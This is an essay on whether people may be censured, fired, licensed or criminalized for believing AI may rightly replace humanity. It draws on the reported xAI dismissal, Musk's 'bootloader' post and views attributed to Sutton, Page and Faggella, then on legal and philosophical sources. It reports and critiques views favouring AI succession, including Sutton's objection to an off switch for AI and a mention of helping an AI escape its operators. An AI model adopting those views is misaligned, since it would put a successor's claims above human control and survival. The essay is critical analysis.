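# Penalizing technologists for their beliefs about humanity's replacement by AI

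## The xAI dismissal and what people believe about human replacement

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for artificial intelligence (AI) systems to take humanity's place, even if humans die out. Some people who build AI hold this view, and a few philosophers have defended versions of it in print. Many others find it repellent, which raises the question of whether anyone may penalize a technologist for believing it, and if so, who may do it and whether they may use public censure, dismissal, exclusion from certain jobs, or the law.

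In July 2025 Michael Druggan, an engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, announced on X, which Musk also owns, that the company had let him go. Tech Issues Today quotes him as blaming "things I posted on this account relating to my stance on AI philosophy". Two posts drew most of the attention. In one, he replied "Selfish tbh" (to be honest) to a user who had written that they would prefer their child to live. The post has since disappeared from his account, though a screenshot survives. In the other, he supposed that a future AI might have 10^100 times the moral significance of a human. If so, he wrote, "doing anything to prevent it from existing would be extremely selfish of me", even if the AI threatened him or the people he cared about most.

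The argument in that second post depends almost entirely on its number. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so a single being with 10^100 times one person's significance would outweigh all of them together by a factor of roughly 10^90. If we compare uncertain outcomes in the usual way, by multiplying what is at stake by its probability, a one in 10^90 chance of producing such a being would balance the lives of everyone on Earth. No evidence could push the probability that low, so anyone who grants the premise must accept the conclusion, whatever else turns out to be true. A reader who rejects the conclusion has to question whether moral significance comes in quantities like that, and whether one being's share can outweigh the claims of billions of others.

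After the dismissal, Druggan said that he was not "anti-human" and did not want extinction. He said he believed that moral significance comes from intelligence and emotion rather than DNA. He also stood by the claim that creating superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is "worth the risk" even if it threatens humanity. He had obvious reasons to soften his position by then, but his denial does not contradict his posts. A person can think it wrong to prevent something while dreading one of its possible results, just as a judge can throw out illegally obtained evidence without wanting the burglar to go free. Druggan was still willing to take the risk on behalf of people who had not agreed to it, which is presumably what the parent in the exchange objected to.

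The claim that xAI dismissed Druggan for these posts comes from Druggan himself. Tech Issues Today includes no statement from the company. The closest thing to one is a two-word reply Musk reportedly made to news of the departure, "Philosophical disagreements". PupuWeb, which reports the reply, is not a strong source. The same article repeats, without citation, the claim that about 10% of AI scientists might find human extinction acceptable, which Tech Issues Today traces only to Reddit comments. If Musk did write those two words, they fit Druggan's account but leave xAI's exact reason unclear. xAI might have objected to the belief itself, to the embarrassment of a staff member airing it in public, to the callousness of the reply to a parent, or to the possibility that he would act on it at work. Someone could think the dismissal fair on one of these grounds and unfair on another.

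xAI had already clashed with an employee over a post. In February 2025, according to Tech Issues Today, the engineer Benjamin De Kraker resigned after the company told him to delete a post or lose his job. He had ranked Grok 3, an xAI model not yet released, against competitors' models. Employers of every kind restrict what staff publish about unreleased products, so De Kraker's case needs no theory about beliefs. Druggan's posts, as reported, gave away nothing about xAI's products. They also sat awkwardly with a promise Musk had made in August 2023, to pay without limit the legal bills of anyone "unfairly treated by your employer due to posting or liking something on this platform". PupuWeb reports that he did not intervene for Druggan, and whether the dismissal was unlawful is a different matter from whether it was consistent.

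### Musk's bootloader post

Fifteen months later, on 5 October 2026, Musk published a post that many readers took to express much the same view as Druggan's, or a stronger one. Replying to an account that had recalled him talking about superintelligence in 2014, he called "Propagating super intelligence to the stars" a "great success condition for a biological bootloader". Émile Torres reproduces the post in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026).

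A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup, hands over control and then has no further role. Arena Magazine's *the silicon man* says that if humanity is a bootloader, people exist to bring a superintelligence into being, and afterwards "our last job would be to sit back and watch the show".

Musk had used the image before, to express a fear. Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* quotes his earlier post: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this was, unfortunately, increasingly probable. His prediction seems to have hardly changed between the two posts, but in the later one he counts something very like the outcome he feared as success.

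Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wrote that the "richest man in the world is ready to replace humans with machines". He was commenting on a post by Geoffrey Miller, who thought that Musk had finally made his endgame clear. Dean Ball of OpenAI, a competitor of xAI, read the post similarly on 10 October. He wrote that Musk had claimed that "we are building a successor species" and had also suggested that AI models have moral patienthood, meaning that their interests count morally. Ball then asked others, including the investor Marc Andreessen, whether they believed Musk was right.

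Both readings go beyond what Musk wrote. He did not say that humans will or should disappear, and a superintelligence could spread through the galaxy while people kept living on Earth or went with it. Still, the metaphor favors Marcus's reading. A bootloader's job ends once it succeeds, and Musk could easily have found clearer words to describe humans and machines travelling together. Perhaps the fairest reading is that he gave humanity a purpose without saying what humans would gain from fulfilling it. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) took a similar middle position, describing the remark as a recast warning from a man who still stressed the risks of AI.

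Musk's later interviews are relevant to the post but don't explain it. Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that, in a podcast with the biographer Walter Isaacson, Musk predicted that humans could not stay in control if there were a million times more digital intelligence than biological intelligence. He then expressed a hope about how humans would fare: "I hope the AI is nice to us."

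On 1 December Musk spoke to *Tablet* magazine. According to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026), he wanted a future in which humanity and AI both develop, and thought a pro-human digital intelligence could help people flourish. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) adds that he suggested humans might serve as a safeguard against a hostile superintelligence. He also hoped to see American values built into AI, including "freedom of thought". The safeguard remark fits badly with the idea of humans as a component that drops out once the machine is running, because a safeguard has to stay in place. Marcus's reading therefore looks weaker after December than it did in October. However, Musk does not retract the post or say what he meant by it in either report.

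### Six attitudes under one word

The trouble in interpreting Musk comes partly from the word. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes AI successionists as people who think that AI is humanity's rightful heir, that it is wrong to keep the machines down or even to align them with human values, and that humans should hand the world over to them, even at the price of extinction. Those are several claims, and a person can accept one of them and reject the next. At least six attitudes need separate names:

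- Forecast: the person expects AI to replace humans, and may be horrified at the prospect.
- Acceptance: the person would not mind if it happened.
- Conditional approval: the person thinks replacement would be good if the successors were conscious and in some important way better than humans.
- Non-obstruction: the person holds that nobody may prevent it.
- Duty: the person holds that humans should bring it about.
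- Intention: the person means to bring it about.

Forecasting that AI will replace humanity differs from successionism because a forecaster need not think the outcome acceptable. Musk's 2014 bootloader post, for example, was both a forecast and a complaint. People do confuse the two, and this harms the wrong people. A company or ministry that grew suspicious of anyone who says "AI will replace us" would first target those who are most alarmed by the prospect and say so most often.

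Someone who accepts human replacement and someone who approves of it only under certain conditions can sound alike over dinner, yet reach opposite verdicts on the same AI. Vox reporter Sigal Samuel sat beside a researcher from a major AI company who thought it fine if humans did not survive at all. He reasoned that AI systems learn from human text, so in some sense the human spirit would live on, and "on the cosmic level" he was "okay with it". Taken at face value, the condition that an AI learn from human text rules out almost nothing, because every current chatbot meets it.

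In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander tells two stories about AI succeeding humanity. In the first, humans and robots live together peacefully, some of them merge, and the robots and cyborgs eventually settle the galaxy while ordinary humans stay on Earth or slowly die out. The robots have art, politics and monuments, and remember their makers fondly. In the second, a machine whose only goal is making paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips without being conscious of anything. Alexander could call an outcome near the first story "basically fine", while one near the second would be a catastrophe. His judgment would depend on whether the successors are conscious, whether they are distinct individuals, and whether they care about things like art, science and philosophy.

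Alexander then adds a condition about how replacement happens. He imagines scientists detecting an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans. The aliens are conscious, more advanced than people, and have hopes of their own. Alexander thinks that humans should still fight, and bets that even Larry Page, the Google co-founder who has quarrelled with Musk over this subject, would agree. In his view, rights to life, liberty and property come before any comparison of worth, and aliens who would kill humanity are, roughly as he puts it, less superior to us than they think. He would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that did not want to replace people by force. Someone who approves of replacement only on certain conditions may therefore have stronger reasons for caution than someone who never considers the matter, since a bad successor would waste everything he hopes for. Alexander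 himself concludes that the AIs he would be comfortable ceding the future to "won't appear by default".

A person can oppose stopping AI without approving of human replacement. Ekonomist's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka uyarısı*, a Turkish report, says Musk argued that even if a button could stop AI development, nobody should press it. His reason was about people, since he thought the most likely outcome was extraordinary abundance for everyone, though he put the risk of catastrophe above zero. Druggan also opposes stopping AI, but his reason is the worth of the AI. An investigator who asked only whether they would stop AI would get the same answer from both.

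The belief that people have a duty to help AI replace humanity goes further, because it makes a bystander's inaction a fault. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began in 2022 and wants AI developed as fast as possible, comes close to this belief. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", which on its own expresses only acceptance of replacement. Vox's summary of the movement, that the best thing people can do is to speed up advanced AI even at humanity's expense, describes a duty, but it goes well beyond Verdon's statement.

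An intention is a plan that somebody has adopted, whereas the others are opinions about what will happen, what would be good, or what people ought to do. People often believe they ought to do something and never set about it, and a person could set out to help a machine displace humanity for money or out of spite, with no opinion about the machine's moral worth. Working on advanced AI does not show that someone has this intention either, since most people in the field do that work for other reasons.

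### Sutton, Page, Faggella and Druggan

Richard Sutton is a leading AI researcher and a winner of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. Critics often name him first, but he is tentative in the words most often quoted from him. He was speaking to David A. Price, who wrote a *Wall Street Journal* essay about people he called the "cheerful apocalyptics". Frank Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports that Sutton saw nothing "sacred" about humans and said that if they really were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could", then "I think it would be OK". He did not claim that this condition had been met.

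Sutton also compared making AI to having a child, and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn the child off for misbehaving. The comparison moves him somewhat towards non-obstruction, though he was talking about control, not extinction. It is also lopsided, because parents who don't want an off switch still expect schools, courts and neighbours to restrain a child who turns dangerous, and no child can displace the species. Tech Issues Today reports that Reddit users accuse Sutton of pushing "succession", which would place him nearer to duty. Sutton was speaking on the record about a hypothetical, and nothing in these quotations supports that accusation or amounts to the secret hope in Landymore's title.

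Page's case is harder because all the evidence of his views comes from other people. The argument took place at Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015. In the *Business Insider* account that Alexander quotes, Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to future digital life forms, and Musk answered that yes, he was pro-human. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, recalled in his book *Life 3.0* that Page had argued that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Landymore got this line from Price's essay. Vox makes the stronger claim that Page thought "we should let digital minds take over".

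"Desirable" suggests approval, and Vox's phrase would add that people shouldn't obstruct the change. None of the accounts describes him speaking of human extinction, and a next step in evolution need not wipe out the previous one. The evidence is other people's memories of a conversation at a party eleven years ago, and one of those people was his opponent in the argument. A historian could use it with care, but it would be very weak grounds for penalizing anyone. Most people's opinions on the subject leave even less evidence.

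Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher and entrepreneur, popularized the phrase "worthy successor", meaning an AI with enough moral worth that it ought to inherit the future from humans. In September 2025 he organized an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences, where he told the audience that they could tie their moral aspirations forever to "23 chromosomes" or could ask "the cosmic questions". In Vox's summary, he described consciousness as a flame and humanity as the torch that carries it for now, and asked: if AI could carry the flame further, shouldn't people let it take over? He told the *Wall Street Journal* that creatures with opposable thumbs would not remain the seat of all moral value until the end of the universe.

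The flame argument is a demanding form of conditional approval, since a machine without consciousness would not qualify, however clever it was. Landymore also reports Faggella as arguing that creating a worthy successor should be the purpose of developing AI, which is a claim of duty subject to the same condition. Of the four, Faggella goes furthest in saying what humans ought to do, and he organizes and persuades in public. His symposium also let an opponent speak, the former congressman Brad Carson, who wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave for coming.

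Druggan belongs under non-obstruction. In his long post he wrote about what would be selfish "of me", so strictly he stated a rule only for himself, but in his reply to the parent he applied the same standard to someone else. He also moved some way towards duty when he said superintelligence is "worth the risk", because he was then endorsing its creation, not just declining to stand in the way. He has disowned any wish for extinction, and nothing reported about him shows an intention to cause it.

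If xAI dismissed him for his position alone, it dismissed a man whose stated views are no more extreme than Faggella's and who differs from Sutton most clearly in tone. Unlike either of them, he worked at a company that was trying to build what he was writing about. A critic of the posts may think this is the fact that matters, but it is a fact about his job, and it would be equally true of a colleague who held the same opinion and kept quiet.

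### Torres's objection to the label

Torres, a philosopher who writes against Silicon Valley's visions of the future, argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the word successionism misleads even when people use it accurately. As journalists use the term, a successionist wants people to build autonomous machines from scratch, which then displace humans as an invasive species displaces an island's animals. Many influential technologists reject that. They want our successors to be transformed humans who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. Torres argues that the biological species would still end, and that readers who have learned to worry only about successionists will overlook this larger group.

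Torres breaks the larger outlook into two steps. The first is to create or become a new, posthuman species, and the second is to let that species replace humanity. People who accept the first step but reject the second hold what Torres calls the "coexistence view" rather than the "replacement view". Torres does not believe that coexistence can last. In Torres's view, once posthumans run the economy, the sciences and politics, ordinary humans would contribute nothing and would use resources that posthumans could put to their own purposes, so posthumans would have little reason to keep them around for long.

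Torres gives three examples. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that humans will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and has signed up with Nectome, a company that offers to preserve brains so that they can be digitized later. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that digital human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations". Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning that superintelligence would kill everyone, once wondered aloud whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around.

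These examples do not carry equal weight. Yudkowsky's remark, if Torres conveys its context fairly, directly concerns whether biological humans should continue. Amodei's is a speculation about a future technology in an essay about risk, and Torres concedes that he would probably never say in public that the species should die out. Torres charges him with pro-extinctionism on the grounds that extinction would follow from what he hopes for. That prediction assumes posthumans would let humans live only if they were useful, which people who hope for coexistence deny. Torres may be right that they are naive, but someone who fails to see that his hopes would lead to extinction does not therefore want it.

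The complaint about journalists is also a little unfair to Vox, whose definition Torres quotes. Samuel distinguished between the groups at the symposium: transhumanists, who want to upgrade the species through technology; posthumanists, who want descendants that leave humanity behind; and others who would let AI take over. Some attendees did not accept the successionist label.

The objection is a good one as a point about rules, though. Suppose a laboratory refused to employ successionists, in the ordinary sense of the word. That rule would exclude the researcher who told Samuel that human text was legacy enough, but probably not a biologist at the same table. The biologist wanted AI to work out how best to merge with humans and then to control its own evolution, and he accepted that only a select group of people would make it through the change. For anyone outside that group, it is hard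 to see what makes the biologist's preferred future better than the researcher's.

Widening the rule to cover transformation brings in far too many people. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports that Musk argued in a television interview that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI, and he has said that he founded Neuralink, his brain-implant company, to help with that. A rule broad enough to cover the biologist would need a way to exclude surgeons, implant engineers and everybody who hopes for a much longer life.

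Other related views don't involve anyone dying. Torres describes *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a course called "Plan A", as a future in which people willingly hand all power to trustworthy AIs and live on in comfort under them. Alexander, who helped lay out the plan, has argued for it over a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI, which he thinks would condemn humanity to "permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". One critic on X called this a preference for human disempowerment, and Torres calls Alexander a pro-extinctionist. The pro-extinctionist label is hard to reconcile with Alexander's 2024 essay, in which he insists that no superior being may take the world by force.

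Anyone who wants to forbid or punish a belief about human replacement therefore has to say first what is wrong with it. The objection might be that existing people would die, that the biological species would end, that humans would lose control, or that the people affected had not consented, and each objection applies to a different set of people. If the objection is loss of control, the ban would cover Alexander's plan as well as Faggella's symposium. If it is lack of consent, the ban would not cover Alexander, and the first question for the biologist is who would do the selecting.

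## What counts as a penalty, and who can impose one

Suppose the AI researcher who was "okay with" human extinction over dinner had said so from a conference stage, under his own name. People who objected could simply argue with him, or they could press for a law that would send him to prison. Between those extremes lie six other responses, and severity increases roughly in this order:

| Response | Who can impose it | What he loses |
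|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | Anyone | Perhaps the argument |
| Public censure | Anyone with an audience | Reputation |
| Shunning | Friends, colleagues, conference organizers, landlords, suppliers | Company, invitations, collaborators, sometimes services |
| Refusal to hire | Any employer, for its own posts | One opportunity, or a career if every employer refuses |
| Dismissal | His current employer | Income, colleagues and unfinished work |
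| Loss of access or authority | An employer, for its own systems; a government, for secret ones | The most sensitive part of the work, though perhaps not his salary |
| Denial of a license | The state, or a body acting on its authority | Every lawful way of doing that kind of work |
| Criminal punishment | The state alone, after a conviction | Money or liberty, and a clean record |

This ranking of penalties is only approximate. Loss of access ranks above dismissal because its strongest form excludes an engineer from more work. A dismissed engineer can apply to a rival, but one whose government withdraws his security clearance can't do secret work at any company. Still, an engineer who loses access to one project but keeps his salary may be better off than one who loses his job. Severity also depends on how many people impose the penalty. It is a small loss if one friend stops speaking to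 an engineer, but it may be worse than dismissal if his whole profession does.

A penalty is a burden that somebody places on a person because of a belief. Rebuttal isn't a penalty, because the critic offers reasons, and the believer can answer them and sometimes win. Censure is a judgment on the believer, and it can hurt him even if he had the better argument.

### Blame and the needs of a post

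Some burdens carry no blame. A medical school that fails a student in anatomy stops him from becoming a surgeon, but nobody thinks worse of his character. Similarly, an eligibility rule sets a condition for holding a post and is justified by what the post requires. If a company moved the researcher off its most sensitive project, he would lose the same thing whether it was applying such a rule or expressing disgust.

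In an influential 1965 essay, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that punishment expresses condemnation of the offender, which separates it from "nonpunitive penalties" such as parking tickets, demotions and failing grades, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment*. His use of "penalty" is awkward here, because people who want to penalize a belief usually do mean to condemn it. *Punishment as Language*, a journal article on the same idea, distinguishes the "hard treatment" in a punishment from the message it carries. In practice the two go together, since imprisoning someone also expresses condemnation.

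If an employer applies an eligibility rule selectively, that is one sign that the rule carries blame. A company might reasonably bar anyone who would put another goal ahead of human safety from guarding its most powerful models. That rule would exclude a successionist who was ready to act on his belief, but also an engineer who would sell a model to pay his debts or give it to a foreign government out of patriotism. If the company screens only for successionists, it is probably condemning them as well as protecting its models.

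Feinberg's test can also identify a punishment that officials call something else. In 1956 the US government deported a man named Nestor for having belonged to the Communist Party from 1933 to 1939. Under the Social Security Act, he then lost the old-age benefits he had qualified for a year earlier. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court held that this loss was not punishment. *The Expressive Theory*, a set of teaching notes from Pomona College, lists the Communists who lost their benefits among the key points of Feinberg's essay. Congress might have had an ordinary reason for not paying pensions abroad, but the rule covered only people deported on certain grounds, so disapproval seems to be part of the reason for it.

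### *United States v. Brown*

Five years later the Court considered another burden on Communists, and this time ruled that it was punishment. Archie Brown had worked on the San Francisco docks for more than 25 years and had never hidden that he was a Communist. His union local elected him to its executive board three times, starting in 1959. That year Congress made it a crime for anyone who was a Communist Party member, or had been one in the past five years, to hold union office or most union jobs. Congress wanted to prevent political strikes, but prosecutors did not allege that Brown had ever proposed one, and the trial court refused to let his lawyers prove that the union had not been involved in a strike since 1948. He received a six-month sentence.

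In *United States v. Brown* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the statute by five votes to four. The majority held that it was a bill of attainder, a legislative act that punishes particular people or groups without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. The government had argued that the statute did not punish anyone because it aimed to prevent future harm, not to avenge past wrongs. Chief Justice Earl Warren replied that it would be "archaic" to limit punishment to retribution. He pointed out that society imprisons criminals partly to stop them from doing more harm, and that this does not make prison any less a punishment.

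Warren's argument shows that a burden meant to prevent harm can still be a punishment. Not every such burden is one, though, since a health authority that quarantines a traveler restrains him to prevent harm without punishing him. Warren's comparison with banking better explains the difference. A 1933 law barred people who worked for firms that sold new securities from also serving as bank directors, because they might steer the bank or its customers into those securities. Warren accepted that law because the double role would tempt anyone, so the law condemned nobody in particular.

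He wrote that a legislature could also name a disease that causes uncontrollable seizures and bar people who have it from operating dangerous machinery, since the name would be shorthand for the danger. Membership in the Communist Party was not shorthand for a willingness to call political strikes, because people join parties without accepting everything the party stands for.

Justice Byron White, writing for the four dissenters, thought the rules for bankers and for Communists were alike because each excluded a whole group when only some of its members might abuse a post. He also cited a case in which the Court had let a state bar convicted felons from practicing medicine, although some felons reform, and complained that the majority had not tried to distinguish it. White was right that all these rules generalize, but the rule about felons may differ because a felon has already had a trial,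 whereas Congress had simply decided what people like Brown were likely to do.

A licensing rule may or may not count as a penalty. Warren cited a West Virginia law requiring physicians to hold a license, which the Court had upheld because it set general qualifications for everyone who wanted to practice. He also cited a Missouri rule from after the Civil War that made clergymen, among others, swear that they had taken no part in the rebellion. The Court had struck that rule down as punishment, even though the state only stopped the priest in the case from working as a priest and did not imprison him for his past.

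A federal statute barring successionists from AI laboratories would look more like Missouri's oath than a medical license. Congress would presumably be worried about sabotage or reckless release, and would be using people's opinions to predict them, much as it used party membership to predict strikes. The prediction would still rest on opinion, although publicly calling oneself a successionist is better evidence of one's opinions than a party's platform is of its members'.

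Under Warren's opinion, Congress could still remove dangerous people from unions by writing a general rule about acts or characteristics and letting courts decide who met it. For example, Congress could exclude anyone who had tried to help an AI system escape its operators' control. The Court did not decide Brown's free speech arguments. The ban on bills of attainder binds only legislatures, so it would not have helped Druggan.

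### Pressure from other people

People can penalize someone without using the law. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill described "a social tyranny more formidable than many kinds of political oppression", a passage Linda Radzik quotes at length in *The Ethics of Social Punishment*. Mill granted that social penalties are usually milder than legal ones, but thought they leave fewer means of escape and reach further into the details of life. For instance, someone whose neighbors disapprove of them has no right of appeal and no set date when the disapproval will end, unlike someone given a criminal sentence.

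Mill still thought people could show disapproval. When someone harms others and the law is not a safe remedy, he allowed punishment by "general disapprobation". Radzik takes this to support social punishment for people who harm others, but not for people who harm only themselves. A successionist who keeps his opinion private harms nobody by it, and one who builds a machine that threatens other people plainly might. Urging others to build such a machine lies somewhere in between. (Mill also argued that everyone else loses when a society silences its dissenters, which is a separate objection.)

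Radzik calls punishment by employers, teachers and parents formal social punishment, because they act in established roles. She is mainly interested in the informal kind, which includes rebukes, pointed avoidance, boycotts and shaming on social media. She starts from a definition that philosophers developed for the criminal law. On this definition, punishment intentionally harms people because they seem to have broken a rule, and it expresses disapproval. The punisher must also have the authority to impose it, so a mob that beats a convicted criminal commits assault rather than punishment.

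This definition is hard to apply to a belief, because it is unclear which rule a person breaks by concluding that a conscious AI might deserve to succeed humanity. Critics could reply that some beliefs are blameworthy in themselves, as many people would say of the belief that one race may exterminate another. They would then need to show that successionism is such a belief, which is harder for the versions that rule out force. The definition also requires intention, so a company that dismisses someone only to protect its reputation harms him but doesn't punish him. xAI's reasons for dismissing Druggan are unclear.

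Radzik argues that social punishment should aim to put moral pressure on wrongdoers to make amends. Whether a particular punishment is permissible then depends on what the person deserves, the good it does for society, and whether the punisher has the authority to impose it. An engineer who has released something dangerous can make amends by stopping, telling the public what he knows, and helping to repair the damage. Someone whose only offense is an opinion can make amends only by changing his mind or pretending to, and pressure is more likely to make him pretend.

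### What Bengio, Miller and Torres have called for

Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for his work on the methods behind modern AI, has come closest to asking for criminal punishment. In autumn 2023 the journalist Garrison Lovely, interviewing him for the *Jacobin* article *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, asked about Larry Page's reported claim that arguments against building superintelligence are speciesist. Bengio answered that Richard Sutton had made the same arguments as Page. The article quotes Sutton as saying in July 2023 that "we should not resist succession". Sutton was arguing against obstruction, a much firmer position than the hypothetical he later gave the *Wall Street Journal*.

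In the transcript of Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, Bengio says that these arguments give him the creeps and that "I personally think this should be criminalized", as human cloning is. When Lovely asks what exactly the crime would be, Bengio says it would be building, or working towards building, AI systems that could overpower humans and "have their own self interest by design".

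Bengio's proposal would penalize conduct. A ban on cloning does not apply to people who merely think cloning is harmless, and Page and Sutton would not break a law like Bengio's by talking. An engineer who had no opinion about humanity's successors but built a banned system for money would break it. According to the summary at the top of the interview, though, Bengio wants to criminalize Page's "AI aspirations", which is a much worse idea. His actual proposal also needs some limits, since "work towards" could cover a theorist who never builds anything.

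Bengio also suggested that only trustworthy people might be allowed to build such systems, as with new drugs and aircraft. By "trustworthy" he seems to have meant people who can show that they can build them safely, which would make this an eligibility rule. He did not say whether a successionist could qualify.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller looks to social pressure for penalties. He first wrote about it as a forecast, in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), where he imagined the public coming to see AI researchers the way it sees Nazis or arms dealers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task.) Parents would disown them, spouses would divorce them, landlords would refuse to rent to them, and private schools would turn away their children. Lawyers, caterers and janitors would avoid their companies for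 fear of sharing the stigma. Miller ruled out violence and took no position on whether such a backlash would be good.

His forecast is almost a list of the details of life Mill had in mind, and it includes children, who have done nothing wrong. Oxford Public Philosophy's *Everyday Punishment*, a review of Radzik's book, notes that social punishment often burdens third parties, although the reviewer finds it plausible that people can practice it well.

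Miller later argued for the stigma himself. In *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people*, he calls for denouncing those who lead the AGI industry, work in it, fund it, lobby for it or defend it on social media. He includes people who work on safety at AI companies. After months of shame and ostracism, he would offer them "a path towards redemption", in which they expose what they saw at their former employers and join the fight against superintelligence. This resembles Radzik's idea of amends, and it makes some sense for people who can resign. But defending the industry online is only speech, and Miller would treat people who do it much as he treats the engineers who build the systems.

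Miller's main argument is that if people say an industry is recklessly risking the lives of everyone's children but won't condemn anyone for it, the public will conclude that they don't mean it. He may be right, and the argument supports saying openly that the work is wrong, but it does not show that the people doing it should lose their friends and homes.

One person who replied to Miller accepted that the work was evil but warned that calling every worker evil closes off communication and gradual change. The same person called Page and Sutton evil without hesitation, reasoning that anyone who endorses omnicide after reflection is evil. This commenter saves the harshest verdict for an opinion, while Bengio would have the law deal with builders and leave opinions alone. The verdict also goes beyond the evidence. In a 2015 talk that Jacobin quotes, Sutton imagined AI killing everyone and asked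 whether it was so bad that humans were not the final form of intelligent life. He came close to accepting the outcome but did not recommend it.

Miller answered that a decade of polite dialogue had failed. An OpenAI employee who works on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend, doubted that the tactic would work and said that comparisons with Nazis made him less willing to talk. The employee is not a neutral judge, but he is one of the people the stigma is meant to influence. Miller's plan could still work without persuading him if it deterred recruits and investors.

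Stigma can also lead to law. In his 2023 essay, Miller argues that public revulsion made it fairly easy to ban chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s. He is writing about bans on activities, but the same process could produce a ban on people. Those who support shunning as a gentle alternative to legislation may therefore help bring that legislation about.

Émile Torres is among the harshest critics of these visions of the future, but favors the mildest response to the people who hold them. Torres writes that they do not advocate any response to AI utopianism "that goes beyond debate and persuasion". Torres also censures people publicly, since most readers would take the label "pro-extinctionist" as a grave charge against Scott Alexander as well as a criticism of his argument. Such censure is compatible with a commitment to persuasion, but it has to be accurate.

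### What each step has to justify

A critic who rebuts the researcher at a conference needs only a reason to think he is wrong. A critic who censures him should also have understood him correctly and have grounds for thinking that the belief reflects badly on him. People who stop inviting him or working with him need a reason to think that argument is not enough. An employer that refuses to hire him should be able to say how his belief affects the job. One that dismisses him needs a better reason, because by then he may have moved cities or turned down other work. Whoever takes away his access should be able to say what he might do with it that a colleague would not. To deny him a license, the state would have to make that case for every employer at once, and to imprison him it would have to show that he had done something wrong enough to forfeit his liberty.

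Heavier penalties need stronger justification, partly because the losses are bigger and partly because mistakes are harder to correct. If a critic misreads the researcher, the researcher can reply the next day. If one company misjudges him, a rival can hire him and profit from the error. But if a licensing authority misjudges him, no employer can hire him for the work, and he never gets the chance to show by doing it that the fear was unfounded. Calling the measure preventive doesn't solve this problem, because a mistaken prediction harms him as much as a mistaken verdict.

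Shunning is hard to place in this order. A person who declines to have dinner with the researcher does not owe him a hearing. But when thousands of people decline together, he may lose as much as he would under a law, and he has no court in which to answer them. Someone who organizes a campaign like Miller's therefore has to justify the whole burden the campaign is meant to create, including the burden on the researcher's children.

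## The case against policing thought

Heavier penalties need better reasons, but many lawyers and philosophers think no reason can justify penalizing a thought. Criminal lawyers express this in the Latin maxim *cogitationis poenam nemo patitur*, roughly "no one suffers punishment for a thought".

People usually make four claims to defend the maxim that nobody should suffer for a belief as such. A belief on its own harms nobody. People cannot choose their beliefs at will, so pressing them to change is useless and blaming them is unfair. Nobody can inspect another person's mind without abusing them. And a person's thinking is theirs to govern. If all four are true, the maxim covers even the belief that AI may take humanity's place. But some of the claims are much stronger than others, and they protect people from different things.

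### Whether a belief can do harm

Mill held that society may use power over someone against his will only to prevent harm to others, and a successionist who keeps his opinion to himself harms no one. But the law also punishes people for creating risks, and a reckless driver commits a crime even if he hits no one.

In *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* (2018), Gabriel Mendlow, who teaches law and philosophy at the University of Michigan, argues that some thoughts are as risky as reckless driving. His main example is a firm intention to kill. Someone who forms that intention has committed himself to watching for a chance and taking it, and people tend to stick to their decisions. Mendlow thinks such a person, if competent and equipped to kill, could be at least as dangerous as someone who keeps volatile explosives.

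Mendlow borrows from R. A. Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, a distinction between thoughts that are complete in themselves and thoughts that call for action. An intention to rob a bank calls for action, and it fails if the person never acts. Beliefs are usually complete in themselves, so someone can believe for forty years that conscious machines would deserve the future, do nothing about it, and leave nothing unfinished. Of the attitudes that people call successionism, only the intention to bring about human replacement clearly resembles the intention to kill. A belief that everyone has a duty to help bring it about is closer to that intention than a forecast is, because beliefs about what one should do can incline a person to act.

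A belief injures nobody by itself, but it may make an injury more likely. Whether that matters depends on how much it raises the risk. Legislators who punish reckless driving can count the people reckless drivers kill, but they have no comparable figures for people with opinions about AI replacing humanity.

### Locke on force and belief

John Locke worked out the best-known version of the claim about control while in exile in the Dutch Republic, and published it in 1689 as *A Letter Concerning Toleration*. Many of his contemporaries thought a Christian ruler had a duty to suppress religious error. As Goldie explains in *Locke on Religious Toleration*, they relied on St. Augustine, who had read "compel them to come in" in Luke's Gospel as permission to coerce people who strayed from the Church.

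Locke replied that a ruler's tools are outward ones, such as fines and prisons, which cannot produce belief. A man who fears prison can attend the approved church and recite its creed. But his fear gives him no evidence that the creed is true, so he cannot come to believe it just because believing it would be convenient. If only sincere faith can save his soul, a ruler cannot save it by persecuting him.

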